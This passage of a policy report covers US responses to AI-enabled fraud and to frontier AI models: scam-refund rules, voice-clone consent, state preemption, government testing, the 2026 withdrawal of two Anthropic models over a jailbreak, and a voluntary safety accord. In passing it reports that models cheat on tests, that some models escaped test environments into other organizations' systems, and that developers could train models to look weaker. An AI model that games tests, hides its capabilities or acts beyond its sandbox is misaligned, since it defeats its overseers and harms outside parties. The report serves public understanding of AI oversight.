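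Congress could also make banks bear more of the losses. American banks generally have to refund payments a thief made, but not payments a customer was tricked into making. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most of these victims, up to a limit, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, though it can also delay legitimate ones. The rule doesn't help people who pay in cryptocurrency unless the bank intervenes when they first move money to buy it.

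### Duties on platforms and AI companies

The government may be unable to reach a foreign scammer, but it can often reach the companies whose services the scammer uses. The SCAM Act would require online platforms to verify advertisers' identities and take reasonable steps to keep out fraudulent ads. This would help against fake celebrity endorsements, which scammers often promote through paid ads, but not against scam phone calls.

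The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorized copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In the copyright section of its framework, the White House asks Congress to consider such a law. The surgeon in the fake video could use it to get the video taken down, but the removal rule would not help someone who hears a fake voice once on the phone, because there would be nothing to remove.

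None of these bills would make a voice-cloning company check that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six cloning products and found that four had no effective way to check for consent. A simple check, such as having the speaker read a random sentence aloud, would stop some careless or opportunistic criminals. Organized groups could switch to software that runs on their own computers, so the benefit would probably be limited. The Framework doesn't rule out a federal requirement for such checks, and an existing agency such as the FTC could enforce it.

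### When could a state penalize the developer?

Under the Framework, states would keep their general fraud laws but could not penalize an AI developer for a crime that someone else commits with its model. The actions a state could still take against the developer would depend on the developer's own conduct.

Suppose a man uses a commercial voice-cloning service to imitate a woman's son and steal $20,000 from her. Her state could probably sue the company for deceptive advertising if it had falsely claimed to check every speaker's consent. The state could probably also act against the company if it had knowingly helped him. But the state could not fine the company merely because a customer had used its product to commit a crime.

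A state might pass a law requiring voice-cloning companies to verify consent and call it consumer protection. But the Framework protects laws "of general applicability", and a rule for voice-cloning software alone doesn't fit that description well. A company could also argue that the state was regulating AI development, which the Framework would forbid. It is also unclear whether a victim could sue the company for negligence under state law, since damages compensate the victim and may not count as a penalty.

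The White House's position has some merit. A developer can't foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and states don't normally fine a phone maker because a swindler used its phone. The comparison is weaker for a product built to copy voices, where fraud is an obvious risk and a consent check is fairly cheap. When the scammer is abroad, the company may also be the only party a state can reach. If Congress adopted the limit on states without creating a federal duty, a voice-cloning company that made no false promises would have little legal reason to check whose voice it was copying.

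## Can national security agencies judge the most capable AI models?

Federal agencies can test some frontier models for some dangers, mainly hacking. But the main testing center is small, and it gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees. The Framework asks Congress to give national security agencies enough technical capacity to understand these models. Before Congress acted, the Trump administration went well beyond that request when it forced two of the most capable models off the market for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026.

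### What testing a model involves

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could break into an electric utility's computers. Its testers might build a copy of a typical utility's network, give the model ordinary hacking tools, and see how often it gets in. They need to run the test many times, because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or because the developer's safeguards made it refuse. A successful result can be misleading too, since models sometimes cheat on tests. The agency therefore needs people who understand both hacking and AI models, and AI companies can usually pay them far more than the government does.

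The testers also need the model early, preferably with its safeguards switched off. Users may later find a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards, so the agency has to know what the model could do without them.

Secure computers matter when the test itself is secret. If testers send questions about a weakness in a military system to a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them. The agency can avoid this by running the model on its own machines. But the developer then has to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole a copy would have the whole product.

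Only people with classified knowledge can judge some of an AI model's answers. For example, a tester who has never seen a nuclear weapon design can't tell whether a design the model describes would work. Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

The results are of little use without a plan for acting on them. If a model proves good at finding flaws in hospital software, someone has to warn the software's makers, give them time to fix it, and decide whether the model's release should wait.

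### Who does the testing

The government's main contact with AI developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with a September order from Trump that told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for backdoors and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

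CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before release, and CAISI had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the five companies.

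CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to a company blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. The Institute for Progress instead gives an operating budget of $15 million, which it considers too small for the center's tasks. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for computing in New Jersey, the entire $15 million would rent about 1.3 megawatts of computing capacity for a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

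CAISI also has little independence. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so excluding a disfavored company's former staff makes hiring harder. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

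Other agencies have skills and resources that CAISI lacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, has its own hackers and can use classified information. The Energy Department's laboratories have nuclear weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest computers. In May the Defense Department reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreements put advanced models on secure machines, but they don't necessarily let the department test those models for dangers.

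To bring in more technical staff, the government plans to hire about 1,000 Tech Force fellows a year for terms of one to two years, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The program favors people early in their careers. It could help with routine testing, but a fellow who waits six months for a security clearance may have only six months left to work.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary system for reviewing the strongest ones. The NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

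A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If a company planned to give a model to banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The company could also offer the government only two days of access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

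The test covers only hacking, so the system wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing a pathogen. CAISI might still catch the danger under its own agreements. Trump didn't specify what should happen if the NSA found a model too dangerous to release. He stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing.

The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures come closest to the Framework's request for plans to reduce the risks, and they would help communities more directly than the testing would. But the order provided no new money.

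### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign. It restored them on 1 July.

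RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the government cited technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, which Amazon apparently reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The agencies still had until 1 August to build the review that Trump had ordered, so there was no official standard for judging Fable 5.

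The legal basis was also weak. Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But a foreign customer with a Fable 5 account has only potential access to answers that the model hasn't yet written. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a "release" of technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The department could in principle have put the models' weights on its list of controlled items instead. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for them, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

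Officials may still have had a good reason to act. If they believed the jailbreak would help foreign hackers, they had to use the quickest power available. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The public can't judge whether the action was justified, because the government never showed what the jailbreak made possible.

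### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone but said it limited access at the government's request. OpenAI also said it did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

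OpenAI was formally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that this made the request a threat, and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A single episode of less than two weeks is weak evidence for a permanent system, but it does show that the government can delay a release without any legal power to do so.

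The administration finished its review framework in early August and briefed the leading AI companies on it, but did not publish it. According to Techdirt, Axios reported that the framework would exclude open models, which anyone can download and run. This exclusion is strange because a developer can't recall an open model after release, so early testing matters more than it does for a model kept on the developer's own servers. One possible reason is that many strong open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA.

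Conner also asks whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, Britain's better-funded institute could lose early access to American models, and CAISI could lose a useful partner.

The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. In early November the administration was still refusing to release that information, according to The Information.

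Keeping the test problems secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to look weaker. But the government could publish the deadlines, the choice of partners and the procedure for challenging a decision without revealing any test questions.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

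The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A government review in the last weeks before release could easily come too late to prevent such accidents, because they can happen while the developer is still testing. The accord's controls are better suited to this risk because they would apply from training onward.

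Like the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

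On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls, which will settle what the auditors should check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The accord may make companies more careful, but it does little to help the agencies understand the models. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the terms Mascellino describes don't require anyone to send the results to CAISI or the NSA.

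### Is a new law necessary?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that existing arrangements were enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models for testing since 2024, and other leading developers had just agreed to do the same. A few weeks before releasing a model with important new abilities, companies could share it with the government, which could respond through existing channels without a new law. The institute warned that any "choke point" Congress created for safety would become a political weapon for a later administration.

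A month later, the choke point existed anyway. The institute could reply that the Commerce Department misused the export rules and should be stopped from doing so again, but a company in Anthropic's position needs a quick way to stop it. An article on Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. That may be right, but an informal request is much harder to challenge, and a developer that expects approval in two weeks has little reason to sue.

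Supporters of a statute disagree about how much power it should give the government. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the June order has the right structure but should be mandatory. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president. He points out that without such limits, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

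A law would also have to define which models need testing. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that developers can stay just below a threshold or make a model much more capable after training with little extra computing. It recommends using any threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities, checks for major changes after training, and regular updates to the criteria.

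The First Amendment may be another reason for limits. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even if they don't. Courts have generally expected a government that licenses speech to decide quickly, get prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. Under such rules, the Commerce Department might have had a few days to show a judge what the Fable 5 jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do with other models.

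The case for a statute looks stronger after June, because developers now face government intervention even without a new law. But a badly drafted statute could make matters worse by explicitly authorizing officials to block models without setting clear criteria for doing so.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requests much less than either side of this debate. Congress could satisfy its request for technical capacity by funding more staff and computers. The White House also advises Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, but Congress could still expand CAISI under that advice. The Framework also asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress. An official who can privately delay a model is well placed to apply such pressure,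 so this request supports legal limits on the administration's own review.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would address parts of the problem, but none had become law by early December. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates from 26 February. A 2024 bill of almost the same name would have established CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in statute. That could make it harder for a White House to sideline the center, especially if Congress also protected its director and its right to publish.

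The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is much stricter. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Developers could therefore no longer decline to give access.

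Conner describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks and the government's power to restrict models. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would cover models based on their capabilities, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the website LessWrong. Agencies would learn from incident reports about failures that testing had missed, but only after those failures had happened.

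Like the pending energy and fraud bills, all of these will expire with the current Congress. Conner wants the next Congress, which Democrats will control, to hold hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay if this one doesn't. Democrats can schedule hearings themselves, but a law limiting the president's control over new models would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
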